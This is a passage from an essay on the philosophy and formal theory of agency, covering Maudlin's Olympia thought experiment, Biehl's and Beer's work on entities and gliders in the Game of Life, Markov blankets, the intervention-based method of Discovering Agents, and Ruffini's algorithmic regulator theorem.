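To show the conflict, he starts with a machine called Klara, which runs the program and stores its data in a row of water troughs. A full trough represents 1 and an empty one represents 0. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to do as little as possible:

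- Put the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during the toothache. If Klara visits a trough twice, put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe.
- Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm ignores what is in them, so it isn't computing anything of interest.
- Add a float to each trough, and chain each float to a spare copy of Klara that a wooden block holds still in the state that Klara had reached at that trough. If the water level ever differs from the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops and the copy takes over.

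With the original data, no float moves and every copy stays still. Olympia is still running the program, because it would have handled any other data correctly, so it has a toothache by the first claim. If someone disconnects the copies, only the arm is left. There is then no toothache, by the second claim. But the activity is the same in both cases, so the experience must also be the same, by the third claim.

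Smaller changes have the same effect. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing but would jam the gears if they ever started to turn. Or the chains could rust until they would break if a float pulled on them. A defender of the first two claims has to say that the toothache disappears the moment the chains become too weak, even though nothing ever pulls on them.

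The connection with laws is easy to state in symbols. Let D be the law that Klara follows, where a state s includes both the machine and its data, and let h(0), h(1), … be the original run. The arm alone follows a replay law, which at step n produces h(n + 1) whatever s is. Olympia's law is

O(s) = h(n + 1) if s = h(n), and D(s) otherwise.

But h(n + 1) = D(h(n)), so O(s) = D(s) for every s. Olympia and Klara therefore follow the same law for the program's states, though by different means. Jamming the idle copies changes that law without changing the history.

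### Ways out

One answer is that the activity isn't the same, because a process with different counterfactuals is a different process. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If someone removes pins that the ball never comes near, the ball rolls exactly as before, and a physicist would explain its path in the same way. Only the paths it would have taken after other launches have changed. Maudlin's reply seems right, at least in the ordinary sense of "process".

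A defender of the computational theory can instead reject the third claim and say that experience depends partly on what a system is disposed to do, just as a vase is fragile even if nobody drops it. This implies that two episodes in which exactly the same neurons fire at the same times could differ in experience because, between the episodes, someone cut a connection that neither used. Maudlin thinks this contradicts everything known about the brain. It is certainly strange, but no measurement of neural activity could show it to be false, since the activity is the same in both episodes.

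Other critics deny that Olympia runs the program properly. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a real computation the data must be an active cause of what the machine does, and that in Olympia they aren't. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. The point about causes is plausible, because the arm would fill the same troughs if all the floats were missing. It also makes the requirement stricter, since a computation would then need both the right counterfactuals and the right causes in the actual run. Maudlin reaches a similar conclusion. He allows that the right program may be necessary for a mind but denies that it is sufficient, and he thinks the counterfactuals must come from the active parts.

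The most radical answer, which few people will want to accept, is to keep the first claim and give up the connection between consciousness and matter. Bruno Marchal (2009) wrote in an online discussion that arguments like Maudlin's show that consciousness isn't related to physical activity at all, and that physics must be reduced to a theory of consciousness based on arithmetic.

### Replaying a brain

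The arm alone is a kind of recording, and other writers have imagined recordings of brains. In a 1981 story by Arnold Zuboff, a brain's neurons are no longer connected to each other, and a cartridge attached to each neuron stimulates it whenever it would have fired. The neurons, by then scattered across the universe, still fire in the original pattern. Zuboff wanted to cast doubt on the idea that the pattern of firing produces experience.

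Maudlin points out that the computational theory has an easy answer here. Before the change, if neuron A hadn't fired, neuron B wouldn't have fired either. With the cartridges, B fires whether or not A does, so the scattered neurons no longer run the program. Chalmers gives the same reason for denying that a videotape of his life would be a cognitive system. Olympia is harder because it is a replay that keeps all the counterfactuals.

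Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses traces to argue against Chalmers. He defends only a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open physical system goes through the trace of any given automaton as it runs a particular program for a limited time. If the trace is enough for consciousness, the computational theory implies that rocks are conscious, unless there is some limit on mappings. If the trace isn't enough, whether something is in pain can depend on machinery that does nothing during the run. Neither result refutes the theory by itself, but anyone who accepts that counterfactuals matter can't also claim that only what happens matters.

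### The full table

What a system would have done otherwise matters in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system, taken as a whole, make a difference to one another. Its calculations begin with a table that gives the probability of every next state after every possible present state, including states that never occur. This table is the system's law in the sense used here.

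A system of two cells shows why the table matters. Under the first law the cells swap values, under the second they keep their values, and under the third they always become 0:

| Present state | Swap | Keep | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 00 |

If both cells start at 0, they stay at 0 forever under all three laws, so recordings of the three systems would be identical. A simplified version of the theory's measure distinguishes them by treating the four present states as equally likely:

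- Under the swap law, the next state reveals which of the four came before, which is 2 bits of information. If we cut the links between the cells and give each cell random values instead, it reveals nothing. All 2 bits therefore depend on the links.
- Under the keep law, the next state also reveals 2 bits, but each cell depends only on itself, so cutting the links loses nothing.
- Under the reset law, the next state reveals nothing to begin with.

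The scores are 2, 0 and 0. The full theory uses a more elaborate calculation that also takes the present state into account. In a replay, the next frame does not depend on the present one, so all the rows in the table for a given step are the same and the score is 0, as it is for the reset law.

On this theory, Maudlin's metal pieces can make a difference even if nothing ever touches them, because they change the table. Its supporters accept a similar consequence for brains. They predict that a cortex whose neurons are all silent but able to fire could be conscious, but not one whose neurons are all silent because something prevents them from firing.

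The theory applies the table to the physical parts of a machine and not to the program, though, so it isn't a computational theory. Klara and Olympia have very different parts, so the theory doesn't imply that they have the same toothache. It also doesn't independently support the view that counterfactuals matter for consciousness, because it assumes this when it starts from the table.

### Steering in still air

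Agency is a different question, and the role of idle machinery in it is less mysterious. When an aeroplane flies on autopilot in perfectly still air, the autopilot checks the course but never has to correct it. If someone disconnects the rudder and the other controls, the plane continues along the same path, but the autopilot is no longer steering it. The unused connections make this difference because steering means keeping to a course despite disturbances.

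Whether a wolf is chasing a sheep also depends on what the wolf would have done if the sheep had moved differently. Suppose a wolf in a simulated world follows a sheep, and a second world replays a recording of their movements without computing them. If the sheep had turned, the first wolf would have turned too, while the second would have kept to its recorded path. The two histories are identical, but only the first wolf is chasing anything. This doesn't depend on whether either wolf feels hungry, or on whether the right program would be enough to make it feel hungry.

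Maudlin agrees that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on dispositions more than toothaches do, but he thinks the problem remains. Intelligence shows itself in particular acts, and one could build an Olympia that solves a particular problem. The machine would solve it intelligently without the metal pieces and stupidly with them, although its movements would be exactly the same. The autopilot example suggests that this is less absurd than it sounds, because an ability can be present throughout a flight without being used. Still, a stored list of movements produced Olympia's solution, while the machinery that could have worked it out was idle. It seems fair to say that Olympia as a whole was able to pursue the goal, but that its planner contributed nothing on this occasion.

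An action can be genuine even when the counterfactuals fail. Suppose a dog walks across a garden to its food, and a hidden device would have stunned it if it had turned aside. If someone had moved the bowl, the dog would not have reached it. Yet the dog walked to the bowl because it wanted the food, and the device did nothing. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt used similar cases about people to argue that someone can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise.

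The test is therefore how the dog itself would have responded without the device. This test is easy to state for a dog because everyone can tell the dog from its surroundings. It is harder to say whether the metal pieces in Olympia's gears are a defect that takes away the machine's ability to respond, or an obstacle in its surroundings, like the device in the garden.

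## How are an agent's boundaries found when the law is known?

A law doesn't mark where a thing ends and its surroundings begin. B3/S23 sets each cell's next value from that cell and its eight neighbours, and it works the same way inside a glider as in empty space. An observer has to decide which cells make up the glider before asking how it would respond to an obstacle.

### Why a fixed set of cells won't do

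The simplest way to mark out an agent would be to list its cells or particles and follow them. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, give three reasons why this fails, using an imagined simulation of all life on Earth:

- Organisms exchange matter. If we list the particles in a bacterium and look for them later, many will be floating in the water around it, and the bacterium will contain particles that aren't on the list.
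- Organisms move. We could watch a fixed region of space instead, but only until the bacterium swims out of it.
- Organisms might have been elsewhere. If the continents had been in slightly different positions, there would still have been animals, but not in the same places. An animal that ate an apple could also have eaten a pear, and would then have contained different particles.

An earlier method, by Krakauer and colleagues, can update its list from one moment to the next. But it averages over all possible histories, so its list for a given moment is the same in every history.

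Biehl and his co-authors therefore search each history separately for patterns that extend over several moments. The track of a glider is one such pattern, because it fixes the values of some cells at step 0, of partly different cells at step 1, and so on. Most such patterns are arbitrary collections of cells, so an observer needs a rule for picking out the ones that are things.

### Parts that make each other more probable

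Biehl proposes that in a real unit, which he calls an entity, every part makes the other parts more probable. Half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, so anyone who finds one half can expect to find the other. Half a rock is still a rock, and rocks of all sizes are common, so finding one half of a rock is weaker evidence that the other half is there.

To make this exact, we need the probability P(x) of each pattern x. A deterministic law doesn't supply probabilities, so Biehl's examples treat all starting states as equally likely. P(x) is then the probability that a history contains x. Now divide x into parts x₁, …, xₘ and calculate

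log₂ [ P(x) / (P(x₁) × … × P(xₘ)) ]

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Biehl repeats the calculation for every possible way of dividing x into two or more parts, and calls the lowest result complete local integration. He counts x as an entity if this number is positive. Two unrelated things don't count as one entity, because the division that separates them gives 0.

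The smallest case is a single cell with the value 1 at two consecutive steps. There is only one way to divide this pattern.

- If the law copies the cell's value, the pattern has a probability of 1/2, and so does each of its parts. The result is log₂ [(1/2) / (1/4)] = 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity.
- If the law ignores the old value and flips a fair coin each time, the pattern has a probability of 1/4. The result is log₂ [(1/4) / (1/4)] = 0 bits, so it isn't an entity.

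A recording of 1 followed by 1 looks the same in both cases, and only the law tells them apart.

The measure also depends on which starting states are likely. If the cell starts at 1 with probability p and the law copies it, the measure is log₂ (p/p²) = −log₂ p, which is 10 bits if p is 1/1,024 and 0 bits if the cell always starts at 1. The copying is equally reliable in both cases, so the measure increases with rarity as well as cohesion.

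It can still find an agent, however, under the masks that hid the agent from every test of a single pattern. If all starting states are equally likely, they are still equally likely after a mask flips some of their cells. Each masked pattern therefore has the same probability under the masked law as the original pattern had under the original law, and gets the same score.

### Two cells, with and without noise

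Biehl works through two tiny examples in full. In the first, two cells each copy their own value over three moments. There are four possible histories and 203 ways of dividing the six values in each. Every history contains eight entities, each scoring 1 bit. For one cell over all three moments, dividing the pattern into single values gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/8)] = 2 bits, while dividing it into two parts gives 1 bit. The lowest result counts, so the pattern scores 1 bit.

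No entity includes values from both cells. A pattern that includes both has a probability of 1/4, the product of the probabilities of its values in each cell (1/2 each), so it scores 0. This is the desired result, since the cells are independent. But two of the eight entities, one for each cell, consist of a cell's first and third values without the second. Biehl finds such entities counterintuitive. They also mean that the measure produces overlapping patterns instead of one boundary around each thing.

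The second example adds noise. At each step, the two cells both keep their values with 97% probability, and change to each of the other three combinations with 1% probability. A cell that keeps its value for one step now scores 0.97 bits. Patterns that span both cells can also be entities, though much weaker ones. For example, the pattern in which both cells keep their values for one step scores about 0.014 bits. The score is low because each cell keeps its value 98% of the time, so two independent cells would both do so 96.04% of the time, slightly less than 97%.

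Some entities pass from one cell to the other, which is a good sign because a glider has to do the same. But 0.014 bits seems too little to make two cells into one thing, and someone would have to choose any higher threshold.

Biehl and colleagues had earlier tried a simplified version on the Game of Life. They used a grid of 4 by 4 cells with edges that wrap around, looked at steps 8 to 10, and tested only the division into single cells. A score above zero on this test is necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to be an entity. The blank grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. The difference is presumably due in part to how common blank grids are, since many starting states die out before step 8.

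The researchers then chose a history with a moving shape and compared all patterns that fix 14 cells at each step. The best pattern scored 54.4, and its cells shifted as the shape moved, but so did the cells of the worst pattern. When the researchers moved the whole starting state down by one cell, the original choice of cells scored 39.8, and shifting that choice down by one cell brought the score back to 54.4. So the measure can in principle follow something that moves and could have started elsewhere. The researchers describe the results as inconclusive about whether the measure tracks the structures that matter for agents.

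### Actions in a world where the law does everything

An action is usually something that an individual makes happen, as opposed to something that merely happens to it. In a cellular automaton, though, the law makes everything happen. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, get around this by asking what the surroundings leave open. In their definition, an entity acts at step t if there is another possible history in which

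1. another entity occupies the same cells at step t,
2. all the other cells have the same values at step t as in the first history, and
3. the two entities differ at step t + 1.

An observer inside this world would be part of the surroundings, so it would be in the same state in both histories and couldn't predict what the entity would do next. The two entities may differ in the values of their cells or in which cells they occupy, so moving can also be an action.

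This definition of action is very broad. In the example without noise, a cell that stays at 1 counts as acting, because it could have been at 0 in the same surroundings and stayed at 0. Differences due only to noise also count. In the noisy example, Biehl found two entities that are identical at one step, with identical surroundings, and differ at the next step only by chance. Biehl and Polani expect a good definition of entities, or a later account of goals, to exclude such cases, but Biehl acknowledges that his own definition of entities doesn't.

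Perception has a similar definition. For entities that have the same past up to step t, two states of the surroundings count as the same perception if they lead to the same probabilities for the different next steps.

In the noisy example, Biehl considers an entity and one alternative future for it. At the first step, only one cell lies outside the entity. If this cell is 0, the entity's own future has a probability of about 99% and the alternative about 1%. If the cell is 1, these probabilities are reversed, so the entity perceives the cell's value. In the example without noise, nothing outside a cell affects it, and no entity perceives anything.

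Because entities can overlap, two alternative futures can occur together, and then their probabilities don't add up to 1. Biehl therefore has to choose alternatives that exclude each other, and the results vary slightly with his choice. Neither he nor Polani defines goals, so their work covers only acting and perceiving.

### Everything a glider can survive

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Randall Beer starts with a familiar pattern, the glider, instead of a general measure. He applies the ideas of biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who describe a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts.

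Beer first settles where the glider ends. Its five live cells turn into the next glider shape only if the cells next to them are dead, so he counts those dead cells as part of the glider. Here is the shape he calls the wedge, with # for a live cell, o for a dead cell that belongs to the glider, and + for the cells immediately around it:

```
  + + + + +
  + o o o + +
+ + o # o o +
+ o o o # o +
+ o # # # o +
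+ o o o o o +
+ + + + + + +
```

The glider has 22 cells, 17 of them dead, and 24 cells surround it. The same numbers hold for the other shape in its cycle, the rocket.

The 24 surrounding cells can have 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different settings. Beer tried every one on both shapes, with all cells further out dead, and checked whether there was still a glider at the next step. The survivable settings fall into six classes:

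| Shape | What happens to the glider | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | Continues as if alone | 8,320 |
| Wedge | Stays a wedge and keeps its direction | 21,112 |
| Wedge | Reverses direction, without becoming its mirror image | 34,816 |
| Wedge | Reverses direction and becomes its mirror image | 8,192 |
| Rocket | Continues as if alone | 15,456 |
| Rocket | Stays a rocket and turns by 90 degrees | 7,040 |

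All other settings destroy it, which is 99.57% of them for the wedge and 99.87% for the rocket.

Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for the full range of interactions that a thing can survive. Beer admits that this is an unusual use of "cognitive" and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The term reflects the idea that settings in the same class leave the glider in the same state, so its later behaviour can't depend on which one it met. Biehl and Polani think their definition of perception generalises Beer's classes.

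A wedge that survives one step may not survive later ones, because its surroundings also change according to the law. Of the 72,440 settings in which a wedge survives one step, it survives two steps in only 4,458 and more than ten in 2,241. Beer also shows that two gliders can't change each other's direction on an otherwise empty grid, because every class with an unusual effect requires live cells in at least two separate places around the glider, and another glider can touch it in only one. So when two gliders meet, either both continue as if alone or at least one falls apart.

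Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derive the same classes without trying every setting. They describe the glider as a network of 352 processes. Each process sets one cell's next value from a 3-by-3 patch of cells, and 5,912 links show which processes depend on which. The glider's shapes and the transitions between them follow from this network. When they also allow the next ring of 32 cells to take any values, fewer than 0.2% of the states with a glider in the middle still have one a step later.

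The cells that matter for the glider's survival change from step to step and include cells outside it. So even a precise boundary around a thing doesn't contain everything its existence depends on.

Beer already knew what a glider was, so his method doesn't find unknown things. He defines a glider by its diagonal movement. Of the 512 possible patterns of 3 by 3 cells, 16 move this way, and all are rotations or reflections of the wedge or the rocket. Biehl points out that Beer gives no general rule for what counts as an entity, and that unclear cases, such as a structure that briefly stops maintaining itself, would require further decisions.

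Researchers also dispute whether a glider has anything like a goal. Beer suggests that survivable surroundings are good for the glider and destructive ones are bad. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on the same theory of life, objects that survival alone doesn't make anything better or worse for an organism, which must also regulate itself with respect to the limits of its survival. Beer replies that different surroundings leave the glider in different states, which affect what it is sensitive to afterwards. For example, a wedge can survive more than three times as many settings as a rocket. Some states are therefore safer than others, but nothing in the glider works to reach the safer ones. Di Paolo's objection therefore seems right about gliders, even if it turns out to be wrong about the theory.

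### Markov blankets

Another popular way to draw the line uses statistics. Let I be the variables inside something, E the variables outside it, and B the variables in between. B is a Markov blanket if

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

This means that once we know B, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made blankets central to a theory of life. He divided B into sensory variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and active variables, through which the inside affects the outside. In a bacterium, the surface receptors would be sensory and the tails it swims with would be active.

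Biehl and colleagues think that Friston's method can handle organisms that exchange matter, because it recalculates which particles interact as they move. They are less sure that it can handle moving agents in a world like the Game of Life, where each cell always interacts with the same neighbours.

A more basic problem is that blankets are too easy to find. In Life, the next state of any block of cells depends only on the present state of the block and the ring of cells around it, so anyone who knows both learns nothing more from cells further out. The ring is therefore a blanket between the block's next state and the rest of the grid. Because the law is local, this is true whether the block contains a glider, half a glider or nothing.

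The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues make a related criticism. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a statistical model and show which variables can be ignored, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish Friston blankets without further assumptions about what the variables stand for and which blankets matter. The empty block in Life supports their argument, since it has a Pearl blanket but isn't an organism.

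### Searching unlabelled data for blankets

Blankets might still be useful for finding candidates. Real boundaries always leak, since an agent that nothing could affect would never learn anything, so a practical search has to tolerate a small amount ε of shared information between inside and outside. Mutual information measures this in bits, as how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A program can search a recording of unlabelled variables as follows:

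1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N groups, putting variables together if they have a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether each group has a blanket, up to a leak of ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and sort the variables again.
5. Label the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything outside the group as external.

In trials on simulated worlds with a few simple controllers, such a program soon merged the controllers into one agent if they shared resources or otherwise affected one another. This happened because the program can only respond to a leak by using fewer groups. It is a serious weakness in a method for finding agents, since many of the agents people care about trade, talk or fight. The program also tended to mislabel variables that rarely changed, unless the recording was very long.

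Agents that all did the same thing counted as one. For example, solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way formed a single group that passed the blanket test. Suppose the sun is out half the time at random, and two panels each switch on exactly when it is. An observer who knows one panel's state then knows the other's, so the panels share 1 bit, the most that two on–off variables can share. A panel shares no more than that with its own motor. If the observer takes the sunlight into account, the shared information falls to 0 between the panels, and also between a panel and its motor if the motor simply follows the panel.

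An observer who knows the law doesn't have to rely on a recording, because they can simulate the same world with one panel in the shade and see which motor stops. *Discovering Agents* bases a method on interventions of this kind. But the observer still has to start with a list of variables, such as "panel" and "motor".

### What the law leaves open

Even with the right criterion, the search may be impossible in practice. Biehl considers a Life grid of 7 by 7 cells at three moments, too few for a glider to complete its four-step cycle. This history has 147 values, and a table with a probability for every combination of them would need 2¹⁴⁷, or about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴, entries. Because Life is deterministic, only 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) of these combinations can occur, one for each starting state. But there are still roughly 10¹⁸⁸ ways to divide the 147 values into parts. Biehl proves that dividing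 the whole history is enough to find every entity in it, without testing each smaller pattern separately, but the number of divisions still grows faster than exponentially with the size of the history.

A faster computer wouldn't help with the choice of variables. In Biehl's first example, two cells x and y each copy their own value. We could describe the same system with variables u and v, where u is the value of x, and v is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same. Physicists do something similar when they describe two bodies by the position of one and the distance between them.

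| x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second description loses no information, because each row can be read in either direction. Under the same law, u and v also keep their values forever, but the entities change. In the first description, "y is 1 at both steps" is an entity that scores 1 bit. In the second, it isn't a pattern, because a pattern has to give each variable it includes a single value, and y is 1 when (u, v) is either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Instead, "v is 1 at both steps" is an entity, which means that the two cells differ.

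One could try to settle the matter by choosing the variables that make the law simplest. This works fairly well for Life, where using variables that combine distant cells would turn a short rule about neighbours into a long one. It doesn't help with the two copying cells, because the law is equally simple in both descriptions.

Beer faces a similar choice when he counts the states a glider can be in. If position matters, there are infinitely many on an unbounded grid, but if only shape, orientation and handedness matter, there are 16. Counting shape alone leaves two, the wedge and the rocket, and reduces the six classes of survivable surroundings to four. Beer thinks this last count best fits the glider's own point of view, because a glider cannot tell which way it faces. He still uses 16, because outside observers describe its behaviour in terms of direction.

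These examples give some support to Abel and colleagues' argument that agency always depends on the observer's choices. They call a set of such choices a frame of reference, a term from physics, where a passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform. Physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, and everybody accepts that neither is the passenger's true speed. Observers who use (x, y) and (u, v) can also translate everything they know about the two cells, and they will agree on the probability of every event. But they will still disagree about which events to call entities, and the law gives neither of them a reason to change their choice.

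## How can interventions show that a system has a goal?

Once observers have agreed on a list of variables, they can intervene on the system by setting one variable to a chosen value from outside, then see which others respond. They can't do this with a recording. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

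Kenton and colleagues' example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau's method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

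### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7. Other values of p and q can make left the better choice:

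| p | q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. Here the arrows are D → X → U. A mechanised causal graph adds a further variable for each of these, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on the ones that point to it. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. Mechanisms can affect one another, and the search for agents relies on this:

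1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change the first and draw an arrow if the second responds.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Check whether V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else. If it does, W matters for its own sake.
3. Check whether the response disappears when V no longer affects anything else. If it does, V's mechanism was responding because of what V brings about.
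4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the decision aims at.

The mouse's rule responds to both p and q. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, it has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from p fails the first check. The arrow from q passes because U already affects nothing else. It also passes the second check, because the mouse has no reason to respond to q if its choice doesn't affect where it ends up. D is therefore a decision aimed at U, and the mouse's position is only a means.

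In the rock example, the variables are the rock's size and the flow of water. Widening the pipe changes how the flow depends on the rock's size, but the rock stays the same size. No mechanism responds to a change in another, so neither variable is labelled a decision.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues imagine it playing many rounds, with each change to a mechanism lasting through all of them. The observer records the mouse's choices after it has finished learning. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single round afterwards is an ordinary intervention, and the mouse has no time to adapt its rule.

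Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always make the best choice. Without this assumption, the experiment shows that the mouse's rule depends on the cheese, but not that the mouse wants it. A mouse that hated cheese but always made the worst choice would respond to every change in the same way as one that liked cheese and always made the best choice. Interventions therefore don't remove the ambiguity between goals and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

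Another assumption rules out agents that share a utility. If a robot assistant has the same goal as its owner, the method counts the two as one agent.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it to work the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so that combined system is an agent. Similarly, a program trained by rewards usually isn't an agent once its policy is frozen, but the training process is.

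Kenton and colleagues think it is an important insight that we have to consider how a system was created, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They admit that this requirement may seem inconvenient.

This is a good account of where a thermostat's goal comes from, but it makes agency depend on the past. By the same reasoning, an insect with fixed reflexes would be an agent only together with the evolution of its species. Even the rock would be part of an agent if a plumber had chosen it to fit the pipe. An observer who knew the present state of the rock and pipe and the law they obey couldn't tell the plumber's rock from the accidental one without working out where it came from.

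The definition also requires more than steering. A thermostat steers in that it brings the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window. To be an agent by itself, it would also have to change its rule if its switch began to have a different effect.

### What counts as a mechanism?

The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its reading. If the modeller includes all three, the blueprint is a decision that aims at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings, the blueprint is a decision that aims at producing a certain thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find each label reasonable in its context and say that decisions and utilities are relative to a frame.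 Abel and colleagues hold a similar view.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. Some learning programs have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed graph, these are two agents, an actor that aims to choose the actions the critic rates highly and a critic that aims to predict accurately. A coarser graph of the same program shows a single agent that aims to get reward.

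*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more serious objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids the problem by defining goal-directedness for ordinary causal models.

The Game of Life shows why the distinction is hard to draw. Suppose a machine in Life took the place of the mouse. Making the floor slippery and moving the cheese once would both mean rearranging the cells around the machine without changing Life's law, B3/S23. The two changes would differ only in how long the new arrangement lasts and whether the machine has time to learn about it. An observer who knows the law can therefore simulate every experiment on the mouse without imagining different laws, but has to decide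 how long a change must last to count as a change of mechanism.

### Switching a regulator off

A cheaper experiment is to switch the supposed agent off and compare the results. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, considers two deterministic programs, a world W and a regulator R, which exchange signals for N steps while the world produces a record of N bits. R could be a thermostat, for example, and W the room, the heater and the weather, with the indoor temperature as the record. To switch the regulator off, Ruffini replaces it with a null regulator that sends 0 at every step. The gap is the difference in complexity between the two records:

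Δ = K(record with R off) − K(record with R on)

With a good thermostat, the temperature cycles within a narrow band and has a short description. Without one, it follows the weather.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics found their definitions loose and their proof unconvincing. Ruffini makes the claim precise by saying that R contains a model of W if the two share information, which he measures by how many bits one saves by describing them together:

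M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

His theorem concerns an observer who has the record x from the run with R on, and who considers each program of ℓ bits to have a prior probability of 2⁻ˡ. It says that

P(W, R given x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the gap is 100 bits and a particular world and regulator share only 20, the probability that this pair produced the record is at most C × 2⁻⁸⁰. The proof is short:

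- Before seeing x, the observer gives the pair a probability of about 2^(−K(W, R)). All programs that print x have a combined probability of about 2^(−K(x)). Given x, the pair's probability is therefore about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)).
- By the definition of M, K(W, R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
- Anyone who has W can run it with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least the complexity of the "off" record, minus a constant.
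- Substituting these gives at most C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)), and leaving out K(R) can only raise the bound.

### Why one simple record proves little

Ruffini explains in an appendix why a simple record from a single run doesn't show that the regulator R and the world W share information, though it does rule out some worlds. Among the worlds whose shortest program has m bits, one prints its own program whatever the regulator does, so its record has a complexity of about m. If the actual record is clearly simpler, the observer can rule out that world and describe W by its place in a shorter list, given R and the fact that the record was simple.

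But the saving may be negligible. Removing one world from a list of 2¹⁰⁰ saves about 10⁻³⁰ bits, far less than the constants left out of the theory. Ruffini also imagines a world that computes some number u at each step, multiplies it by the regulator's signal and prints the result. If the regulator always sends 0, the record is all zeros. The observer can then infer that the world does something like multiplying by the signal, but the calculation of u can be arbitrarily complicated.

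What the observer learns also need not come from the regulator. Let E stand for the fact that the record was simple. Up to small logarithmic terms,

M(W:(R, E)) = M(W:R) + M(W:E given R)

so R and E together can carry information about W even if R alone carries none. Ruffini's example takes two independent random strings of n bits for R and E, and lets W = R ⊕ E. Like a random mask, R reveals nothing about W by itself, but R and E together reveal all of it. Comparing the "on" and "off" runs doesn't help, because it only adds another fact to E. (The example illustrates the algebra rather than a real experiment, since two measured complexities are just two numbers and can't contain n random bits.)

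Finally, a regulator can succeed by luck. Ruffini describes a world with a latch. If the regulator's first few signals are all 0, the world prints only zeros, and otherwise it prints a fixed random string z. A regulator unrelated to this world may happen to start with those zeros.

In some worlds, a regulator is unlikely to produce a simple record by luck. If the world prints z ⊕ u, where u is the regulator's full sequence of signals, and u is random, the chance of a record at least 20 bits simpler than N is below one in 500,000. To produce a blank record in this world, the regulator has to send exactly z, so it must contain z. We can infer shared information from a simple record in such a world because every signal affects the record.

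### Adding up the pairs

Ruffini intends the probabilistic theorem to deal with these exceptions. He concludes from it that the total probability of all pairs that share at most Δ − k bits is no more than C′ × 2⁻ᵏ, for some constant C′. This would make a large gap strong evidence that the regulator contains a model. But the bound on the total doesn't follow, because the theorem limits only the probability of each pair, and the probabilities of many pairs can add up to a large total. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but one is certain to win.

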